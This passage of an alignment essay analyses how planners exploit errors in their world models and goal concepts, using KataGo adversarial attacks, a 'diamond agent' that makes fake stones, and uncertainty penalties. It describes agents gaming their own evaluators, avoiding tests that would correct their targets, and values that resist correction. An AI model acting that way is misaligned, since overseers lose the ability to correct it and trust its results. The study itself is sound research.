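Planning about ten times as far with the same guarantee requires a model whose largest error is a hundred times smaller. This is hard to ensure because training lowers an average error, while the formula uses the largest error. If the model is completely wrong about one furnace setting, δ is 1 and the guarantee covers only two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

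The theorem is about whether reversed rankings exist, not how often a planner that keeps learning encounters them. It compares one fixed model with reality. It applies again to the new model after every correction, but the remaining reversals may be tiny or too obscure for any search to find. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. An agent could work well for decades with an exploitable model, or do irreparable damage the first time it acted on a reversal.

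### How easily a search finds errors

How often planners meet such errors has to be measured, but some errors are very easy to find. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) developed a planner that adjusts both the actions and the imagined states along a route. They made very small changes to states far from the goal, and the world model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal from those states in a single step without doing anything.

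The researchers compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Their remedy changes the search but not the model. The planner stops using state gradients, which indicate how to alter a state, and uses only the gradients for actions. Restricting a search in this way can support premise 4, because the planner then finds errors more slowly. But Psenka and colleagues prove that no smooth objective can ignore the state gradients and also ensure that its best plans match the model's predictions. They compensate by periodically running the whole plan through the model and improving it with ordinary gradients.

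Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether training can remove errors of this kind. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis revisits a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to have "squiggles", strange errors on inputs that look typical, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that adversarial training, which finds inputs that fool a network and trains it to handle them correctly, would probably work with enough data and a large enough network.

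Davis describes evidence for both views. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a million points from two spheres, one inside the other, to tell which sphere each point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points, yet most axes of its learned boundary were wrong, so it misclassified some points on the spheres. A search could find these errors even though random testing had not.

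In another experiment, researchers trained image classifiers adversarially, then looked for larger changes to the images that would still fool them. People who briefly saw the altered images tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers. The training had brought the classifiers' categories closer to human ones, which suggests that its corrections had generalised. Davis takes this as a sign that removing the squiggles may be feasible.

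A commenter objects that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for each example the attacker produces. Image researchers usually get both by assuming that a picture keeps its label if it is altered by no more than a set amount. The diamond agent can't assume this, because moissanite, the wrong material, may differ only slightly from diamond on its instruments. A planner that can rearrange its surroundings also isn't limited to small changes.

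### Go programs that train on their defeats

The board game Go provides the most detailed test of repeated correction. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human, but in 2022 an adversary, a second program trained to beat it, exposed a weakness. The adversary let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the ring, which KataGo had treated as safe. The adversary won 97% of its games this way, although amateurs could easily beat the adversary. KataGo's concept of a safe group thus worked in ordinary games but failed when an opponent searched for ways to exploit it.

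KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new version never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the adversary further against the new version, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training, but the researchers still found an attack, using a larger ring, that beat the updated version in more than half of games.

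The researchers next ran the cycle themselves, alternating between training an adversary to find a winning strategy and training KataGo against it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games when KataGo searched very deeply. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched less deeply. All these attacks used rings. To people, the variations looked much alike and were about equally easy to counter, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

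The corrections generalised poorly even in Go, which should be an easy case for premise 4 because every defeat is visible, the program can start again after each one, and the rules never change. This weakens any argument that assumes corrections remove whole classes of errors.

Nine rounds is a short test, however. In the example with 1,000 kinds of false diamond, 387 would remain after nine rounds even if each correction removed a tenth of the remaining kinds, so a planner could easily find another. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

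*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports contests in which one AI agent tried to repair software and another tried to break into it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those wins, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. The rounds were parts of continuing contests, so they weren't independent trials. The defender was editing code, not training a network, so the result is only an analogy for correcting a learned concept.

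*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence, though it adds that developers have made their safeguards much harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training a language model on weaker attacks also made it more resistant to stronger ones it had not trained on, a kind of generalisation that the Go programs lacked.

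### Repairing a model before acting on it

A Go program can lose thousands of games without doing any harm, but other planners' mistakes can cause harm that correcting the model afterwards doesn't undo. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi whose model failed to represent a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car kept driving and dragged the person along.

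In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler explains that Christiano divides the alignment problem into two parts. One is judging a system's actions well enough to give it a good training signal, and the other is avoiding catastrophes. The cycle of search and correction may be adequate when no single mistake matters much, because later rounds can make up for earlier ones. But to prevent a catastrophe, the correction has to come before the agent acts.

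RENEW makes corrections at that stage by having people compare two imagined outcomes, neither of which the agent carries out, and choose the more realistic one. It applies when a world model has learned from a fixed set of data and collecting more would be dangerous, expensive or impossible. The usual approach in that situation is to keep the planner away from states where the model is uncertain, but this also prevents it from using good plans there.

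The question has to be about realism. If a model lets an agent walk through the walls of a maze, people who choose the more successful route may prefer the one that goes through a wall, and so reinforce the error. Training treats each answer as evidence about the world model. The predicted probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the log-probability that the world model gives A minus the log-probability that it gives B. If the model considers A three times as likely as B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 75%. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's probability relative to A's. To choose its questions, RENEW trains several copies of the model and concentrates on states where they disagree.

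The researchers trained world models on 500 recorded moves in simulated mazes and then gave them 1,600 comparisons. The figures are the percentages of moves whose results the models predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

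RENEW removed between 54% and 78% of the errors without any new moves in the maze. In these small worlds, correction looks more like the schedule that removes a fraction of the errors than the one that removes them one at a time.

Comparisons carry much less information than recorded moves. In a separate test, models learning from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become roughly as accurate as models trained on a thousand recorded moves. Repair can also create new errors. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made the model less accurate, while RENEW improved it.

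The experiments replaced human judges with a program that had access to the true rules. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the method for obvious violations, such as walking through a wall, but a person may see nothing wrong with an imagined tray of zirconia. RENEW might not even select the tray for review, because copies of a model trained on the same data may all mistake zirconia for diamond and so agree. The researchers measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the models' predictions but did not test whether a planner could still exploit them.

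### Agents whose weights are fixed

Many AI systems, including most chatbots, stop training before people use them. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then stay the same however many mistakes they make. Such an agent can still revise its beliefs in context, by using new information in its input. If the input includes a failed assay, the agent may infer from that one result that the whole batch is zirconia, whereas gradient descent may need many failed assays to make the same correction.

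If the planner aims at the same variable that the new information changes, the agent may also stop making those stones. But the revision lasts only while the assay result, or a note about it, remains in the input, so an agent that starts its next task without either has its old concept again. The note also doesn't help if the agent's target is too broad.

The KataGo networks were fixed in this sense while the adversaries trained against them, so an adversary could repeat a winning strategy indefinitely. KataGo could still search further ahead before each move, which sometimes helped a great deal. The fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% against a shallow search to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. But the adversary with the larger ring still won 56% of games against a search 128 times as deep as the shallow one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that updates during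 the attack might do better.

Fixed weights also lengthen the time between an error and its correction. Suppose a developer sells 1,000 copies of the diamond agent and retrains the model every six months. If each copy carries out one plan a week, the copies carry out 26,000 plans between corrections. Because they share a concept, many of them may make the same false diamonds. The developer can pool reports from all the copies and correct hundreds of errors in one release, far faster than one agent could correct them week by week. The developer can also test the new version before anyone uses it. But if a copy destroys its owner's mine in the first week, the release six months later comes too late to prevent it.

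## Whether the planner has reason to test its own concept

An assay can correct the diamond agent's concept only if the agent orders one. In the earlier examples, 1% of the stones went to the assayer, but the planner decides what happens to each stone, so the share could be anything from none to all. The agent will learn that its stones are zirconia only if a plan that includes a test scores higher than the same plan without one.

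### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent has to decide how to spend a week. Mining yields one diamond. A factory yields 100 stones, either all diamonds or all fakes, and the agent gives each possibility a 50% chance. Without a test, the agent expects 50 diamonds on average from the factory, so it runs the factory.

Now suppose a free test on a sample reveals in advance which kind of stone the factory makes. If it makes diamonds, the agent runs it and gets 100. If it makes fakes, the agent goes mining and gets 1. The average is 50.5, which is half a diamond more than the agent would expect without the test.

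The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected result of someone who will make the best use of it. This is the best reason to expect a planner to test its own concept. If an agent wants real diamonds and allows that it may be wrong about which stones are real, a free test can raise its expected result and cannot lower it.

The test gains the agent little here because the alternative to the factory is so poor: it saves a wasted week, but a week of mining would have produced only one diamond. The test is worth less than one diamond whatever odds the agent gives the factory, so an agent that has to give up a diamond to run it will skip it. Tests are worth more when the agent can reuse the result. If one test settles the question for a year, and nothing else would reveal the answer, the test is worth 26 diamonds.

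A test also has to be accurate enough to change the agent's decision. If the test is right 90% of the time and the factory fails it, there is still a 10% chance that the factory makes diamonds. That chance is worth 10 diamonds on average, which is more than mining yields. The agent would run the factory whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it. Only a test that is right more than 99% of the time could make it choose mining. The agent counts only expected diamonds, but an owner who would hate to get fakes might still want the less accurate test.

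An agent that is sure of its concept also sees little or no value in testing it. If it is 99.9% confident that the stones are diamonds, it values a perfect test at a thousandth of a diamond. A model with a single category for diamond and zirconia cannot represent fakes, so it assigns them zero probability, and an agent using that model expects no benefit from a test even though it needs one most.

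So far the planner has wanted real diamonds. Suppose instead that it wants only for its concept to register 100 stones, and that it expects a failed test to narrow the concept and send it back to mining. If it runs the factory without testing, 100 stones register. If it tests first, either 100 stones or 1 will register, with equal probability, so its expected score falls to 50.5.

| What the planner tries to maximise | Expected score without a test | Expected score with a free test | Value of the test |
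|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamonds, with even odds of fakes | 50 | 50.5 | +0.5 |
| Real diamonds, with no doubt about the stones | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Stones that its concept registers | 100 | 50.5 | −49.5 |

The planner in the last row will avoid the test, and would even give up some stones to do so, but only if it can foresee how a failed test would change its target. If it expects the target to stay the same, it gains nothing from the test but has no reason to prevent it. The robot-arm and maze planners in the earlier experiments predicted only what would happen in the scene, so they could not foresee a change in themselves.

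### Diamonds and "Liemonds"

An online exchange about whether an AI's goals must withstand deliberate attack used almost the same example. Asked where the attack would come from, one participant, the critic, said it would come from the agent's own planner. The critic described an agent in which one network predicts the future, another suggests actions and a third, the value function, rates the outcomes. The agent uses all three to search over possible futures and picks the action with the best-rated outcome. If the value function rates some bad outcomes abnormally high, that search will tend to find them.

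The critic's opponent, the defender, replied that the planner is part of the agent, and the agent decides what to think about. In training it learned to think about things that led to diamonds, such as geology. It never learned to look for quirks in its own value function, because doing so never led to diamonds. The defender also argued that making convincing fakes takes a different process from making diamonds, so an agent that tries to make diamonds and fails may produce junk but won't produce convincing fakes by accident.

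The critic then introduced "Liemonds", which take far fewer resources to make than diamonds and which the value function rates just as highly. Suppose the agent is choosing what to think about. It could simulate other, possibly hostile, superintelligences, research how to make diamonds, or research how to make Liemonds. A cautious agent rules out simulating the superintelligences because they might manipulate it. It then chooses to research Liemonds because it can make many more of them than diamonds. It never looks for a flaw in its values, because Liemonds are good by its own standards.

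The critic compared this to a person who cares about saving lives and decides that copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation would count as saving them. That person had only ever helped people with biological bodies, but they still think of the idea and don't believe they are fooling themselves.

A second example separates two kinds of self-deception. An agent that wants a million dollars could tamper with its own mind so that it believes it has them. Both participants expect it to reject this plan, because its current value function scores the predicted future, and that future doesn't contain the money. The agent could also print a million counterfeit dollars. If its value function counts counterfeits as money, the predicted future contains what it wants, and it has no reason to reject the plan.

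The defender's point therefore applies to plans that the agent can recognise as deception, but not to an overbroad target, because the planner finds zirconia with the same search it uses to find better ways to mine.

The defender also expected the search to improve itself, but this requires a reward that only real diamonds earn, like the honest jeweller's payments. With such a reward, early success would strengthen the habits that led to real diamonds, so the agent would find more of them and fewer fakes. If the agent's own concept supplies the reward instead, a batch of fakes strengthens the habits that produced it just as much as real diamonds would, and the factory produces far more stones than the mine.

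### How the agent comes up with plans

The defender's strongest argument is that the agent may rarely consider plans that would fool its concepts. Suppose one program, trained on real photographs, generates realistic pictures, and a second, easily fooled program scores how much each one looks like a face. Take 10,000 generated pictures and keep the five with the highest scores. The defender would expect all five to show faces. Pictures that fool the scoring program exist, but a generator trained on real photographs hardly ever produces one. An agent that draws its plans from a generator trained on past successes might be safe for the same reason.

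The critic accepted the prediction about faces and put a limit on the method. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates amounts to about 13 bits of selection, since 2 to the power of 13 is roughly 8,000. The method is safe as long as finding a fooling example takes more bits than that. Suppose one in a million generated plans is a fake that outscores every genuine plan. If the plans are independent, an agent that picks the best of 10,000 has a 1% chance of picking such a fake in any one decision, and a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred decisions.

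The generator can also learn the value function's errors during training. The critic imagined a value function that slightly overrates blue diamonds. An agent trained on its ratings learns to favour blue, and may start painting diamonds if it later finds a bucket of blue paint. The defender doubted that the agent would generalise this way, because it only learns from states it reached in training. For example, an agent that never made counterfeit money in training was never rewarded for the steps that lead to it.

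They did agree about one design. It samples a possible future with a probability proportional to

e^(score / T),

where T is a small number that controls how strongly high scores dominate. If the factory scores 100, mining scores 1 and T is 10, the agent is about 20,000 times as likely to choose the factory. Here the defender accepted that the scoring has to withstand a search for its errors, but considered it a bad way to build an agent, and one that would be hopelessly expensive if it really had to score every future. The critic answered that efficient approximations exist, and saw no reason why the plans an approximation happens to miss should be the harmful ones.

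### Turner's case against aiming at evaluations

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people create this problem by choosing the wrong kind of agent. He considered designs with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which rates them, for example by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. If the designers succeed in making the actor want high ratings, it cares about diamonds only as a means to those ratings, so it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner calls this grader-optimization.

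He illustrates the difference with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike until the first child notices that his model of his mother rates plans more highly when they involve the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush. He then spends less time on his work and more near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find scribbles on a blackboard that made the model return a rating of ten million. The second child wouldn't want to make the scribbles, because they don't involve any work.

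Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally smart actor, and still about 90% confident if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He has the same objection to an agent that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest utility, because the optimizer's curse is strongest in that kind of search.

Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans as such. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. They would be one if their only aim in life were to find the plan they would rate most fun.

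Turner describes how the second child might plan without an exhaustive search. The boy's friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that listening will make him daydream during mathematics, traces the problem to the conversation, and looks for an excuse to leave. His wish to work hard prompts the planning and determines what he plans about. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner concludes more generally that an agent's values direct its search rather than serve as its target. He adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will try to avoid situations that would fool its values.

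This is a good argument for the first row of the table. An agent that wants diamonds and suspects it can't tell them from fakes should test its stones and avoid plans that rely on its weak points.

But the diamond agent, whose planner maximises c, is the kind of agent Turner warns against. In a nearly identical case, he imagines an agent that scores plans by how strongly they activate its human-like concept of diamond, and he expects an exhaustive search to find objects that activate the concept without being diamonds. An optimist who relies on Turner therefore has to replace the planner the argument started with and show that the new one works.

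The replacement can still make mistakes. Another researcher suggested to Turner that the hard-working child might read about brain surgery, decide that it would improve his concentration, and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that this could happen, and claims only that the child doesn't seek out such errors. He also thinks that one desire can lead a person to misjudge what would serve another, as when someone who wants a golden laptop tells themselves that buying it would help the economy.

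Whether the agent sought the error makes little difference to the factory's owner. The agent will pursue a fake it can't recognise if the fake looks like a good way of getting diamonds.

### Does wanting diamonds avoid the problem?

A critic of Turner's essays described an agent that really values diamonds and runs a fleet of diamond factories, where even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is large in absolute terms. The agent discovers a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. Before using it, the agent has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The critic argued that the agent's search for efficiency is in effect a search for errors in its concept of a diamond, and that the agent has to spend effort defending that concept, just as a grader has to defend itself against an actor.

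The reply was that this agent has a reason to be careful, because it may expect that if it loosens its standard today, it will keep loosening it until it makes things it would now call rubbish. So it might first find a way to commit itself to a purity of 99.9%, and only then adopt the new process. This works because the agent notices that the case is doubtful, which it would not do with zirconia that it has always classed as diamond.

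The critic also argued that Turner had compared the two designs too narrowly. An agent that values diamonds directly may have no conflict with itself, but its owner still has to make sure it has the right value, while the agent searches for whatever satisfies that value best. Turner's defender answered that such an agent is no more attracted to outcomes its owner would hate than to outcomes that please them both. That is true of the agent's motives, but it doesn't solve the problem in the factory example, where the outcome the owner would hate is also a hundred times cheaper.

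An agent that aims at evaluations may have one advantage over an agent with a fixed desire for diamonds. If its owner hasn't decided between diamonds and sapphires, the evaluator can give the highest rating to a plan that helps the owner decide, which gives the agent a reason to ask that the other agent lacks. The evaluator could also reward the agent for testing its stones.

Turner's defender pointed out that this requires the plan that improves the evaluation to outscore every plan that fools it. In the third row of the table it doesn't, because testing scores 50.5 and the untested factory scores 100. If the score accounted for the chance that the concept is wrong, the untested factory would get 50 and testing would win by half a diamond. Both designs therefore need a score that accounts for this chance.

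### A mistaken value that protects itself

Even an agent that learns about its mistake may not want to correct it. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment* made this point by reversing Byrnes's example of the moon and the paper circle. Suppose someone already takes the paper circle on their ceiling for the moon, and you tell them they are wrong. To accept this, they would have to start protecting a distant rock they can't reach instead of a piece of paper they can. They refuse the correction because they judge it by what they value now, and the change seems worse to them while they still count the paper as the moon.

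The commenter thinks people do this all the time. Someone who values peace and harmony may avoid every disagreement, which makes the conflicts around them harder to solve. Pointing this out to them rarely helps. Byrnes agreed that such failures happen and that an AI built according to his plan could have them too.

Byrnes and the commenter disagreed about whether experience would change the AI's desire. The commenter described a child who eats as many sweets as she likes, feels sick, and gradually comes to prefer better food. Byrnes attributed the change in her taste to the negative reward from overeating. His plan freezes the AI's desire, so a bad experience would not change it in this way.

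Byrnes expects desires about the distant future to resist change in this way, because an agent that stops wanting an outcome will stop working towards it. He doesn't think every desire does, and an agent that wants to be honest or virtuous may allow that desire to be revised. An owner could try to give the diamond agent such a desire, for example to deliver only stones that it has checked. The agent would then order assays even when it had no doubts. But the owner would have to specify what counts as checking, and the agent's search might find the easiest test that qualifies.

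### Penalties for uncertainty

Engineers have a standard way of including a model's doubts in a planner's score, which they developed for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which replaces the predicted reward r for each step with

r − λ × u,

where u estimates how wrong the model may be about the step and λ sets how much that matters. In practice, MOPO trains several models and takes u from the largest spread that any of them predicts for the next state. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is always at least as large as the model's real error, suitably measured, and λ is large enough, a policy will earn at least as much in reality as its penalised score predicts.

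MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses disagreement between models directly. It trains several models and compares their predictions for each action. If any two are too far apart, the planner treats the action as ending the task with a large penalty.

Both methods discourage model exploitation when the models' predictions reflect their uncertainty. If the robot arm's models had made different predictions about whether the cube would move with the gripper, a penalty would have lowered the score of those imagined grasps. The penalty doesn't account for errors in the target concept, because it depends only on the models' predictions.

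Suppose five models each predict the observations that a plan would produce. A penalty for disagreement depends only on these predictions, and it is zero when they are all the same. If three of the models represent the factory's stones as diamonds and the other two represent them as zirconia, but all five predict the same camera frames, the penalty is zero. It would also be zero if all five predicted the same frames and were all right about the stones, or all wrong.

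The same five models do disagree about what an assayer would report:

| Plan | Three models predict | Two models predict | Penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the stones and leave them in the tray | Clear stones | Clear stones | None |
| Make the stones and have one assayed | Clear stones, then a pass | Clear stones, then a fail | Large |

The penalty applies only to the plan that includes the assay. It is meant to keep the planner away from its model's mistakes, but here it would keep the planner away from the observation that could reveal one. This is a fault if an agent that is still learning uses the penalty, but not in MOPO or MOReL when the agent can't collect new data.

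A better penalty would measure disagreement about the concept itself. Suppose each of the five models has its own version of c, and three versions classify all 100 stones as diamonds while two classify none as diamonds. The average count is 60 and the standard deviation is about 49. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation, the factory still scores 11, which is more than mining scores. If it subtracts 1.3 standard deviations, the factory scores about −4 and the agent goes mining. The owner is then safe from fakes, but the agent has given up the factory without finding out whether it makes real diamonds, which it may well do.

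Changing the penalty into a bonus would lead the agent to order the assay, because it would earn extra for actions whose results its models disagree about. Hansen and Wang's planner similarly sought out likely hallucinations. But the agent would order the assay only because two of the five models predict that the stone will fail. If all five wrongly classified it as a diamond, neither the bonus nor a penalty on the concept would give the agent any reason to check.
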